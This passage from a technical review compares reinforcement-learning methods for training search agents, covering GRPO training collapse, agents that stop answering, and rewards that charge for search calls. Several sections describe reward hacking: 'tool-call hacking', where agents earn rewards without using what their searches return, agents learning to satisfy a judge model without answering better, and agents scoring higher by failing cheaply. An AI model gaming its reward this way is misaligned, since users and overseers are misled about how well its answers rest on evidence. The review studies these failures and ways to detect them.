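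The problem starts with queries that right and wrong rollouts share. A query that appears in every rollout of a GRPO group gets no net encouragement, however good it is, because the advantages within a group sum to zero. Suppose all five rollouts in a group begin with the same good query, and three of them reach the right answer. The query gets an advantage of +0.82 three times and −1.22 twice, which adds up to zero.

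Unlikely tokens can then make the net effect negative. A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises or lowers a token's probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A token with a probability of 10% therefore gets nine times the push of one with 90%. If the wrong rollouts contain many unlikely tokens, the downward pushes are strong. The model also represents similar texts similarly, so pushing down a wrong rollout can lower the probability of right rollouts that resemble it.

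Search makes both conditions more common. When Deng and colleagues trained a 3B model on NQ, the share of wrong rollouts whose first search returned the same documents as a right rollout rose to about 60% by step 140. Retrieved passages also differ from the model's own writing, and the model's responses were less probable in rollouts with more rounds of search.

As correct rollouts become less probable, the model becomes less certain of what it writes, so more of its text consists of unlikely tokens. Training adjusts these tokens strongly, which makes correct rollouts even less probable. In one run, the probability of correct rollouts declined slowly from step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates grew out of control, and training collapsed.

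To isolate the effect, Deng and colleagues took the questions among the first 50 training examples that had both right and wrong rollouts. For each question, they restored the model, applied one GRPO update, and measured whether the right rollouts had become more or less likely. Between steps 120 and 140, the right rollouts became less likely on more than half of the questions.

The frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the model's uncertainty rose, so a steady search count does not prove that training is healthy.

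Their remedy, LLDS, penalizes updates that make an action less likely in a rollout that scored at least as well as its group's average. The reward is still exact match. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four models they tested, while training with the penalty stayed stable. With the penalty, the 7B base model averaged 0.480 over seven test sets, compared with 0.350 at ordinary GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse.

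This is good evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, although a penalty that restrains bad updates might help regardless of what causes them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PPO runs from May 2026 also collapsed, and PPO doesn't grade rollouts against a group.

In the same experiments, the 3B base model tended to search only once, and with LLDS it averaged 0.240 on multi-hop questions. Deng and colleagues then weakened the protection for the tokens of the final answer, to discourage early answers and encourage further searches. The multi-hop average rose to 0.372, while the single-hop average barely moved, from 0.520 to 0.530. The model had probably been searching too little on multi-hop questions.

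### Leaving questions unanswered

An agent can also stop answering without first producing gibberish. Xu and colleagues saw this in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* when they trained agents on F1. The agent's overall score and the share of questions it answered dropped sharply together, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

Suppose an agent answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 45% of those right. If it later answers only 500, still getting 45% right, its overall accuracy falls from 40.5% to 22.5%, but accuracy measured only on answered questions stays the same. If the agent also gives up on the unanswered questions before searching, it searches less and seems more efficient.

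Xu and colleagues argue that the agent avoids the effort of complex reasoning because a missing answer earns the same zero as a wrong one. But this reward doesn't penalize effort, and a guess has some chance of earning credit, so not answering never earns more than guessing. It therefore seems more likely that the agent drifted into not answering, perhaps as part of a wider collapse. Their agents trained on exact match with Search-R1's original prompt also produced refusals late in training, so this failure isn't limited to F1 rewards.

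Adding the Search-R1++ penalties for not searching and not answering prevented the collapse. These are the average exact-match scores over the seven test sets:

| Reward | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| F1 with both penalties | 0.429 | 0.321 |

The penalties were applied together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. *DeepResearcher* (2025), which trains agents on the live web with an F1 reward, uses a harsher rule. It gives −1 for missing tags and other formatting errors, so an agent that omits its answer should score worse than one that guesses wrong.

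### Right answers without support

A right answer may also have little to do with what the agent retrieved. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used the results, and whether the final answer appeared in the reasoning just before it. A judge model made the first two assessments and a text match made the third. The agents mostly did well on the first. The other two varied much more, as these HotpotQA results show:

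| Agent | Exact match | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1, 7B, with format reward | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch, 7B base | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

The two Search-R1 agents were equally accurate, but the one with the format reward used its search results less than half as often. It tended to move straight to the next query without discussing the documents, and kept searching until it ran out of turns. DeSA also scored poorly on using results, although it had cut faulty searches in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Making fewer faulty searches evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent reasons about what it finds.

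These scores measure what an agent writes, which may differ from what its answer depends on. In one rollout, the agent wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and then immediately answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". It may have taken the name from the search results without mentioning it, or it may have already known the name, in which case the searches contributed nothing.

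Xu, Wu and colleagues then added a small reward for reasoning that uses the search results, and called the method VERITAS. Over the seven test sets, the share of reasoning that used the results rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and average exact match rose from 0.431 to 0.447. They phased the reward in after the first pass through the training data. Applying it from the start raised the share further, to 0.766, but raised exact match to only 0.433. An agent can apparently learn to satisfy the judge without answering much better.

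Changing the search results tests more directly whether the agent depends on them. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the text of search results with the word "content". An agent trained by the *DeepResearcher* method wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. Their own agent wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. They describe this contrast as consistent across queries, but illustrate it with only one step.

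Ma and colleagues call this failure tool-call hacking: an agent earns high rewards with well-formed calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls return. They blame rewards for calling tools rather than using the results. But a reward for format and correct answers doesn't increase with each call, so ignored searches may persist because training neither rewards nor penalizes them.

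Tool-call hacking can also involve too many searches. When Ma and colleagues gave the *DeepResearcher* agent more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. If later training removed searches whose results the agent had been ignoring, the agent would search less without losing accuracy. But its answers would still rest on memory, and they would be wrong when the facts changed.

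Their remedy requires the agent to say after each search whether the results helped and to cite the ones it used. During training, they replace cited passages with unrelated text and reward the agent for becoming less confident that the results helped. Using the same tools, the agent scored 67.2% on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for *DeepResearcher*. It was also first trained to imitate examples written by GPT-5, but that step alone gave only 45.5% and 41.9%, so the later training contributed much of the improvement.

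### Checking a lower search count

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with search switched off | almost unchanged on old questions, but poor on recent facts |
| Share of rollouts with no search | rises on obscure or recent subjects, or jumps to nearly 100% |
| Whether the agent found the evidence | falls along with the search count |
| Results by question type | gains on easy questions hide losses on multi-hop questions |
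| Results across the whole run | score or answer rate falls soon after the search count |

Switching search off shows whether the agent's remaining searches help. It shows little about the questions where the agent already skips searching, because it answered those from memory. For those questions, a tester can force a search and see whether accuracy improves. Both tests need some questions about recent or altered facts, because a fixed 2018 Wikipedia can't show when the agent's memory is out of date.

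An average of one search per question could mean one search every time, or two searches on half the questions and none on the rest. The share of rollouts without a search distinguishes these cases. Wang and colleagues counted a rollout without a search as a fault when the question required outside information. If nearly 100% of rollouts have no search, this may indicate zero-call collapse, which can also happen under rewards that penalize searches.

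A tester can check the evidence by counting how often the agent retrieves marked documents, or passages that contain the reference answer. Searching for the answer is easier, but an answer like "1941" can also appear in an irrelevant passage. The agent may not use a document it retrieves, so the tester can also change some results and see whether the agent's answer changes. *DeepStress* (2026) similarly degrades retrieved documents and records whether agents detect and report the problem.

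Grouping the results by number of hops, how well known the subject is and how recent the fact is shows where the agent cut searches. An efficient agent should search less on famous subjects and keep searching on obscure ones. If it cuts searches equally on both, it has probably just become less inclined to search.

The best checkpoint often comes just before a collapse, so its results can make an unstable run look healthy. Plotting accuracy, search count and answer rate throughout training would reveal the instability, and reading a few rollouts at each stage would catch gibberish that still earns rewards. The probability the model assigns to correct rollouts may give an even earlier warning. In the run that Deng and colleagues describe, it began to fall around step 60, about 60 steps before the sharp decline.

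## Rewards that put a price on searching

Some rewards penalize searches, or give a bonus for using fewer, in addition to rewarding correct answers. They score the shorter of two correct rollouts higher, while a correctness-only reward scores both the same. The designs differ mainly in how they decide which searches are excessive.

*SAAS* reports a training run that shows the problem these designs try to fix. The agent was rewarded only for correct answers, and by step 50 it searched in nearly every rollout. The share of its searches that came after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half. On the test sets, only 13–16% of searches by agents trained this way were redundant, so the training curve is better evidence that redundant searching increased than of its exact rate.

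### A fixed price and zero-call collapse

The simplest design subtracts the same amount from the reward for every search. Suppose it subtracts 0.05 per search from correct rollouts, and a GRPO group has two rollouts that are right after one search, one that is right after four, and two that are wrong. With a correctness-only reward, all three correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.82. With the penalty, the two that searched once get +0.92 and the one that searched four times gets +0.59. Training still reinforces the wasteful rollout, but less than the other two correct ones.

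The search penalty matters much more when every rollout is right. Correctness alone then gives each rollout an advantage of zero. If four of the five use one search and the fifth uses four, the penalty gives them advantages of +0.5 and −2.0. Cutting the penalty to 0.001 wouldn't change these numbers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the penalty. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) call this problem sign reversal, where training pushes the agent away from a correct rollout because it used more calls than the others.

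A price can also lead to zero-call collapse. If rollouts that use a tool pay an average charge of $c$, Hu and colleagues' equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D-c).$$

With a penalty on searching, the share of rollouts that search, $I$, falls towards zero even when searching makes no difference to accuracy ($C=D$). That is the aim on questions the agent can answer from memory. But early in training, an agent may search so badly that $C$ barely exceeds $D$ even on questions that need a search, and the penalty can then eliminate searching before the agent learns to do it well. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns about strong tool penalties early in training. Once $I$ reaches zero, recovery is difficult because no rollout with a search remains to show that searching would have helped.

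Penalizing searches in wrong rollouts adds to the danger. On a question the agent would get wrong with or without searching, giving up immediately would earn 0 and searching four times would earn −0.2. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, found that adding a tool-use reward to the correctness reward let their model earn more by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong.

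*SAAS* also reports a run with a fixed penalty. Search calls dropped sharply, accuracy was lower than with a correctness-only reward, and training collapsed around step 250.

### The fewest calls among correct rollouts

Wang and colleagues' method, OTC-PO, compares each rollout with the fewest calls that have produced a right answer to the same question. In the version for GRPO, a correct rollout with $m$ calls earns

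$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right),$$

where $n$ is that smallest number, provided it is above zero. If one search has been enough, a correct rollout earns 1 with one search, 0.87 with two and 0.59 with four. A wrong rollout earns 0 however few calls it makes, which removes the incentive to fail cheaply.

The method takes $n$, the smallest number of searches, from the agent's own attempts and carries it over from one pass through the data to the next. A single lucky guess without a search therefore sets $n$ to zero for that question. The reward then follows a different formula, which gives a correct rollout with one search 0.87 instead of 1.

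The PPO version of OTC-PO has no group of rollouts to compare, so it lowers the reward for a right answer with every search, including necessary ones. A right answer earns 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two. If the agent has a 60% chance of being right after its first search, a second search increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above about 73%.

Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with their own runs of Search-R1:

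| Model | Algorithm | Test set | Searches, Search-R1 → OTC-PO | Exact match, Search-R1 → OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PPO | NQ | 3.28 → 1.04 | 0.449 → 0.446 |
| 7B | PPO | HotpotQA | 3.74 → 1.46 | 0.380 → 0.383 |
| 7B | GRPO | NQ | 1.70 → 0.99 | 0.399 → 0.444 |
| 7B | GRPO | HotpotQA | 2.11 → 1.01 | 0.341 → 0.366 |
| 3B | PPO | NQ | 1.74 → 1.01 | 0.403 → 0.355 |
| 3B | PPO | HotpotQA | 1.72 → 1.03 | 0.279 → 0.260 |
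| 3B | GRPO | NQ | 1.43 → 1.01 | 0.404 → 0.444 |
| 3B | GRPO | HotpotQA | 1.80 → 1.39 | 0.312 → 0.365 |

The 7B PPO agent made about two thirds fewer searches with almost no change in accuracy, so most of the searches that remained after correctness-only training were probably redundant. The 3B PPO agent lost accuracy on both test sets. Its loss of nearly five points on NQ is a little surprising, because those questions need only one fact. The searches it dropped may have been retries after a bad first result.

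The size of the saving depends on the baseline. In the retraining runs from May 2026, 7B agents made 1.3 to 2.0 searches on single-hop questions at their best checkpoints, so the baseline's 3.28 searches on NQ is unusually high. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the agent to make every search count, while Search-R1's prompt allows any number of searches. In the May 2026 runs, stating the search limit in the prompt was enough to make one PPO agent search much less without lowering its score. Some of OTC-PO's saving could therefore come from the prompt.

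In the example Wang and colleagues give, the PPO agent made fewer searches by writing a more informative query, and the GRPO agent did so by answering from memory. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 7B GRPO agent's average number of searches fell from 2.52 to 0.94, and its exact match fell from 0.340 to 0.311. The questions in this dataset combine several facts, so the agent probably skipped some searches it needed.

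### Later criticism of OTC-PO

Fang and Sun criticise OTC-PO for losing accuracy on mathematics, where the tool runs code. They rely on Wang and colleagues' own published results, in which a 1.5B model's accuracy on each of two sets of competition problems fell from 23.3% to 20.0% as the number of calls halved. Each set has 30 problems, so the loss is one problem per set, which is very weak evidence.

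*CRISP* reports a larger test on BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Compared with correctness-only training, OTC-PO reduced the average number of turns from 30.95 to 21.15, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.4%. BrowseComp has about 1,300 questions, and 80% of them were used for training, which left only about 260 for testing. The standard error of each score is therefore about three points, so the loss in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

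Ye and colleagues reran OTC-PO with Qwen3.5 models that had several tools besides search. The 27B agent fell to 0.01 tool calls per rollout after step 300. In a run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success on the training questions also fell. The 4B and 9B agents didn't collapse.

Ye and colleagues criticise OTC-PO for taking its standard from the agent's own rollouts. The standard tightens as the agent finds shorter ways to succeed, and an occasional correct guess can lower it to zero searches. This probably contributed to the collapse, but a larger model isn't necessarily more vulnerable. The 27B runs also used a higher learning rate than the smaller ones, and the OTC-PO agent in *CRISP* still averaged more than 20 turns.

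### How difficult the question is

AdaTIR makes the price depend on difficulty, which it measures by the share of the group's rollouts that fail. It charges only correct rollouts, and only if more than a fifth of the group succeeds. The charge is proportional to

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{N_{\max}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of calls and $N_{\max}$ is the limit. With a limit of four, one call costs about 38% of the maximum charge.

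To prevent sign reversal, Fang and Sun compute separate advantages for correctness and efficiency and limit the second:

$$A=A_{\mathrm{acc}}+0.9\,\mathrm{clip}\big(A_{\mathrm{eff}},\,-0.99|A_{\mathrm{acc}}|-\eta,\;0.99|A_{\mathrm{acc}}|+\eta\big).$$

This applies to correct rollouts, and wrong ones get only $A_{\mathrm{acc}}$. The constant $\eta$ allows a limited penalty when every rollout is correct. If three of five rollouts are correct, each of those three has a correctness advantage of +0.82. With $\eta$ left out, the penalty can reduce this to +0.09 at worst, so training never pushes the agent away from a correct rollout in such a group.

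AdaTIR nearly eliminated code calls on easy mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the 7B agent's average number of calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the seven search test sets, however, a 3B agent's average number of searches fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, while its average exact match rose from 0.300 to 0.313.

Fang and Sun suggest two possible reasons: factual questions need outside knowledge more often than mathematics problems need code, and their training stopped early, at 200 steps. The baseline's lack of variation in the number of searches may also matter. If every training rollout makes exactly one search, every efficiency advantage is zero and the reward for searching less has no effect.

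When Fang and Sun added a penalty for calls directly to the reward of a 1.5B mathematics agent, training became unstable near step 1,100. On the AIME 2025 problems, that agent averaged 0.27 calls and scored 20.0%, while the version with limited advantages averaged 0.70 calls and scored 26.7%. The difference in accuracy is only two problems, so the instability is a better reason to keep the penalty separate from the reward for correct answers.

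### What the model already knows

*SAAS* sets the search penalty for each question using four rollouts with search switched off and four with it on. If enough of the rollouts without search are correct, every search lowers the reward by 0.05. If none of them are correct but at least one with search is, the penalty applies only to searches beyond $N_{\min}$, the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout. In all other cases there is no penalty, because the evidence is too unclear to justify one.

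A fully correct rollout with $N$ searches therefore earns

$$1-0.05N\quad\text{or}\quad 1-0.05\max(0,\,N-N_{\min}),$$

depending on whether the question needs search. With three searches, it earns 0.85 on a question the agent can answer from memory. On a question where another rollout succeeded with two, it earns 0.95.

To guard against zero-call collapse, the search penalty starts only after training on answer quality alone has stopped improving accuracy. It also applies only to fully correct answers, and the two groups of rollouts are averaged separately. In a 3B run, the search count rose to about 2.0 in the first stage and fell below 1.0 after the penalty began, with only a small, temporary drop in score. Applying the penalty from the start produced an agent that searched slightly less (0.95 times instead of 1.13) but was much less accurate (40.9% instead of 45.8%). This supports the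 warning about early penalties, although one training run per version isn't much evidence.

The most useful comparison is with GRPO agents trained in the same study using only F1 as the reward:

| Model | Searches, F1 only → with price | Accuracy, F1 only → with price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2.26 → 1.13 | 46.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 2.21 → 1.25 | 53.6% → 52.8% |

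Agents trained without a penalty for searching searched on 100% of the questions that the test classed as answerable from memory, so they had evidently not learned to skip this category of avoidable searches. With the penalty, the 7B agent searched on 45.9% of these questions, and its share of redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3%.

The paper says the search penalty does not compromise accuracy, which is roughly true for single-hop questions. On the three single-hop sets, the 7B agent's average fell from 2.33 searches to 0.77, and accuracy dropped by only 0.3 points. On the multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the average fell from 3.50 to 1.15, and accuracy dropped by 3.3 points. MuSiQue questions need at least two facts, but the agent averaged only 1.30 searches on them, so the penalty probably removed some necessary searches.

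Rewarding memory also worsens the problem of outdated answers. On the question about Germany's chancellor, an agent that remembers Angela Merkel would usually match the 2018 reference answer without searching. The method would then classify the question as not needing search and penalise every attempt to check. A correctness-only reward favours memory only if searching is less accurate, but this method favours it even when the two are equally accurate.

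### When the agent could first answer

*AutoSearch* charges for searches after the point where the agent had enough information. During training, it asks the agent for a trial answer after each search, using only what it has found so far. Let $t_c$ be the number of the first search after which the trial answer is correct. Leaving out a tiny constant, the reward for search number $t$ is

$$\begin{cases}0.4/t_c-0.05, & t\le t_c\\ -0.1, & t>t_c.\end{cases}$$

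If the second search makes a correct answer possible, the first two searches earn 0.15 each and any later search loses 0.1. In the Britney Spears rollout, the agent could have answered after its second search, so the third would have lost 0.1.

This design resists zero-call collapse by rewarding useful searches. It also adds 0.025 to the reward for each search when none of the trial answers is right, so an agent that fails doesn't score best by giving up early. Other terms in the reward score the final answer and its format, penalise repeated retrieval, and credit searches that bring the trial answer closer to the reference.

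Removing only the efficiency part of a 3B agent's reward raised its average number of searches from 1.36 to 3.28 and lowered its exact match from 44.3% to 43.3%. Rewarding correct answers and better trial answers evidently didn't stop it from searching more than twice as often as necessary. The 7B agent averaged 1.27 searches and scored 48.0%, compared with 2.36 searches and 46.8% for Search-R1.

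*AutoSearch* also measures how often agents could have answered before their last search. The 7B Search-R1 agent trained from a base model could have done so on 6.5–13.0% of questions in the single-hop sets and 30.6–32.4% in the multi-hop sets. With the new agent, these rates fell to about 0.5–1.8% and 5.8–10.1%.

These rates don't measure how often the agent searches when it could answer without searching, because the trial answers begin only after the first search. On the single-hop sets, the agent averaged 1.03 to 1.09 searches, so it seems to search once almost regardless of whether it needs to. By comparison, the 7B agent in *SAAS* averaged 0.56 searches on TriviaQA.

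A correct trial answer may also be a guess. The reward measures only whether the agent could give the right answer, regardless of whether it had good reason to believe it. If the agent guesses correctly after its first search and then finds the supporting page with its second, it is penalized for the second search.

### Which steps mattered

HiPRAG judges the steps one at a time. Its bonus for a correct, well-formatted answer is proportional to

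$$\frac{\text{steps that are neither over-search nor under-search}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

An agent with three sound steps out of four gets three quarters of the bonus. Because the bonus depends on the share of sound steps, an agent can search many times and still receive the full bonus if the judge considers each search necessary. The agent also loses part of the bonus for a wrong step taken without a search, so avoiding search isn't an easy way to increase the bonus.

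When *SAAS* tested this approach at 7B, the HiPRAG agent averaged 2.19 searches, compared with 2.94 for the agent trained on F1 alone, and its accuracy was nearly the same, at 49.8%. But it still searched on every question classed as answerable from memory, so judging individual steps didn't teach it to answer without searching.

*AutoSearch* reports a much worse result for a 3B HiPRAG agent, 7.85% by exact match, compared with 43.6% for the 3B agent in *SAAS*. *SAAS* used a language model to judge the answers, which is more lenient than exact match, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The rerun in *AutoSearch* may have failed, so its comparison with HiPRAG isn't very informative.

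*CRISP* also rewards the share of useful steps, but defines useful by the evidence behind the final answer. Its trained 9B judge labels $K$ tool-using steps in each successful rollout as critical and $T$ as redundant. The rollout then earns a bonus in proportion to

$$\frac{K}{K+\alpha T},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how severely redundant steps count. With $\alpha=1$, two critical steps and one redundant step give 2/3, as do six critical steps and three redundant ones. A long search therefore loses nothing for being long, provided it keeps finding evidence. Wrong rollouts get no bonus.

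The experiments used a version of the open model GLM-4.5-Air, with tools for searching and browsing:

| Training | BrowseComp turns | BrowseComp accuracy | HLE-Verified turns | HLE-Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.53 | 17.6% | 4.38 | 17.1% |
| Correct answers only | 30.95 | 36.2% | 9.86 | 33.0% |
| OTC-PO | 21.15 | 29.4% | 4.55 | 31.9% |
| *CRISP* | 26.28 | 35.7% | 6.58 | 33.4% |

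HLE-Verified is a corrected set of difficult exam questions. On both tests, correctness-only training more than doubled the number of turns and roughly doubled accuracy. *CRISP* then kept nearly all of the accuracy with 15% fewer turns on BrowseComp and 33% fewer on HLE-Verified. So many of the turns that correctness-only training added seem to have been useful, particularly on BrowseComp, and a smaller number were unnecessary.

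Penalizing searches could discourage sensible checks that only rule out a wrong option. The small change in accuracy suggests this did little damage here, but with so few test questions, a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

### A budget fixed before training

In CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues set a budget for each question before training, so that it doesn't shrink as the agent improves. A judge model reduces a successful rollout from an existing collection to the shortest chain of essential steps. The budget, $B$, is the length of this chain. The judge also lists the evidence the steps must find. The 300 training questions have budgets of three to five calls, while the original rollouts used seven to twelve.

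At the default setting, a correct rollout earns

$$1+0.5\tanh(1-u),\qquad u=\frac{\text{calls}}{B}+\text{share of evidence missed},$$

where an exact repeat counts as two calls. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the reward stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the budget is four and the agent finds all the evidence. It earns 1.00 with four calls, 0.62 with eight and 1.23 with two. If it answers correctly with no calls, it has missed all the evidence and earns 1.00. Answering from memory therefore pays less than finding the evidence with two good calls.

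This penalty for missing evidence is one of several protections against zero-call collapse. A wrong rollout can earn partial credit for the evidence it finds, but always less than a correct one, and a wrong rollout with no calls earns zero. Ye and colleagues also add the original successful rollout to each group of eight. If most of the agent's own attempts fail, the added rollout gets a positive advantage and trains the agent back towards using tools. If it scores below the group's average, its advantage is set to zero, so the agent isn't trained to avoid it.

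The 27B agent trained this way levelled off at about three calls per rollout over 1,000 steps, and fewer than 1% of rollouts made no calls. OTC-PO collapsed under the same learning rate and number of steps. We can't tell which protection prevented a collapse, because Ye and colleagues tested removing the penalty for missing evidence only at 9B, where OTC-PO didn't collapse either.

A single trained model offers two settings. A low-effort tag in the prompt selects behaviour trained with a higher price per call, and a high-effort tag selects behaviour trained with a lower one. On GAIA, the settings compare with the untrained models as follows:

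| Model | Calls: untrained → low, high effort | Success: untrained → low, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8.27 → 5.01, 7.60 | 27.5% → 31.9%, 31.9% |
| 9B | 8.26 → 3.42, 4.44 | 40.2% → 39.8%, 43.8% |
| 27B | 10.66 → 5.20, 6.12 | 51.3% → 57.4%, 54.7% |

Over half of the 9B model's reduction in calls at low effort came from rollouts that had used all 20 allowed calls. The share of such rollouts fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. Almost all of those from the untrained model had ended in wrong answers, so much of the reduction came from cutting short failed attempts. But the trained model also searched less when it succeeded, making 57.5% fewer calls on 37 questions that both it and the untrained model answered correctly in every run.

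The 9B agent did worse on multi-hop questions outside its training set. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and to 70.4% with high effort. On Bamboogle, the low-effort agent averaged only 0.50 calls, although the questions need two facts. Ye and colleagues point out that two-hop questions leave fewer needless calls to remove. As on GAIA, the agent probably dropped some necessary calls. A budget based on one set of questions evidently doesn't keep the agent from searching too little on another.

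CARE-PO wasn't generally worse than competing methods on these questions. At 4B, OTC-PO's success rate on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 52.0%, compared with 66.0% for the untrained model. Neither CARE-PO setting fell significantly below the untrained model on any of the four multi-hop sets at that size, and neither differed significantly from it at 27B.

Ye and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent on correct answers alone, so their results show the effect of the whole training method but not how much of the saving came from the penalty for searching. An agent trained only on correct answers might also have learned to avoid hitting the limit, since rollouts that hit it nearly always fail.

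### Savings and accuracy side by side

The models, tools and scoring rules differ, so the savings in different rows aren't directly comparable. The last column gives the scores each study reported.

| Method and test | Comparison | Calls or turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC-PO with GRPO, 7B, HotpotQA | Search-R1 | 2.11 → 1.01 | 34.1% → 36.6% |
| AdaTIR, 3B, seven search sets | Search-R1 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 30.0% → 31.3% |
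| *SAAS*, 7B, seven search sets | F1 reward only | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2% → 48.7% |
| *AutoSearch*, 3B, six search sets | same reward without the efficiency part | 3.28 → 1.36 | 43.3% → 44.3% |
| HiPRAG, 7B, rerun in *SAAS* | F1 reward only | 2.94 → 2.19 | 50.2% → 49.8% |
| *CRISP*, BrowseComp | correct answers only | 30.95 → 26.28 | 36.2% → 35.7% |
| CARE-PO, 9B, low effort, GAIA | untrained model | 8.26 → 3.42 | 40.2% → 39.8% |

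Some studies combine calls and accuracy into one number, which can make a poor tradeoff look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues divide correct answers by calls. By that measure, an agent that goes from 45% accuracy with one search per question to 30% with an average of half a search has improved from 0.45 to 0.60. Ye and colleagues multiply the success rate by the unused share of the 20-call limit. At their 9B low-effort setting, saving one call raises the score as much as adding about 2.4 percentage points of success. That may be reasonable when calls are expensive, but a user who mainly wants right answers would probably choose the high-effort setting, which makes one more call and has a success rate four points higher.
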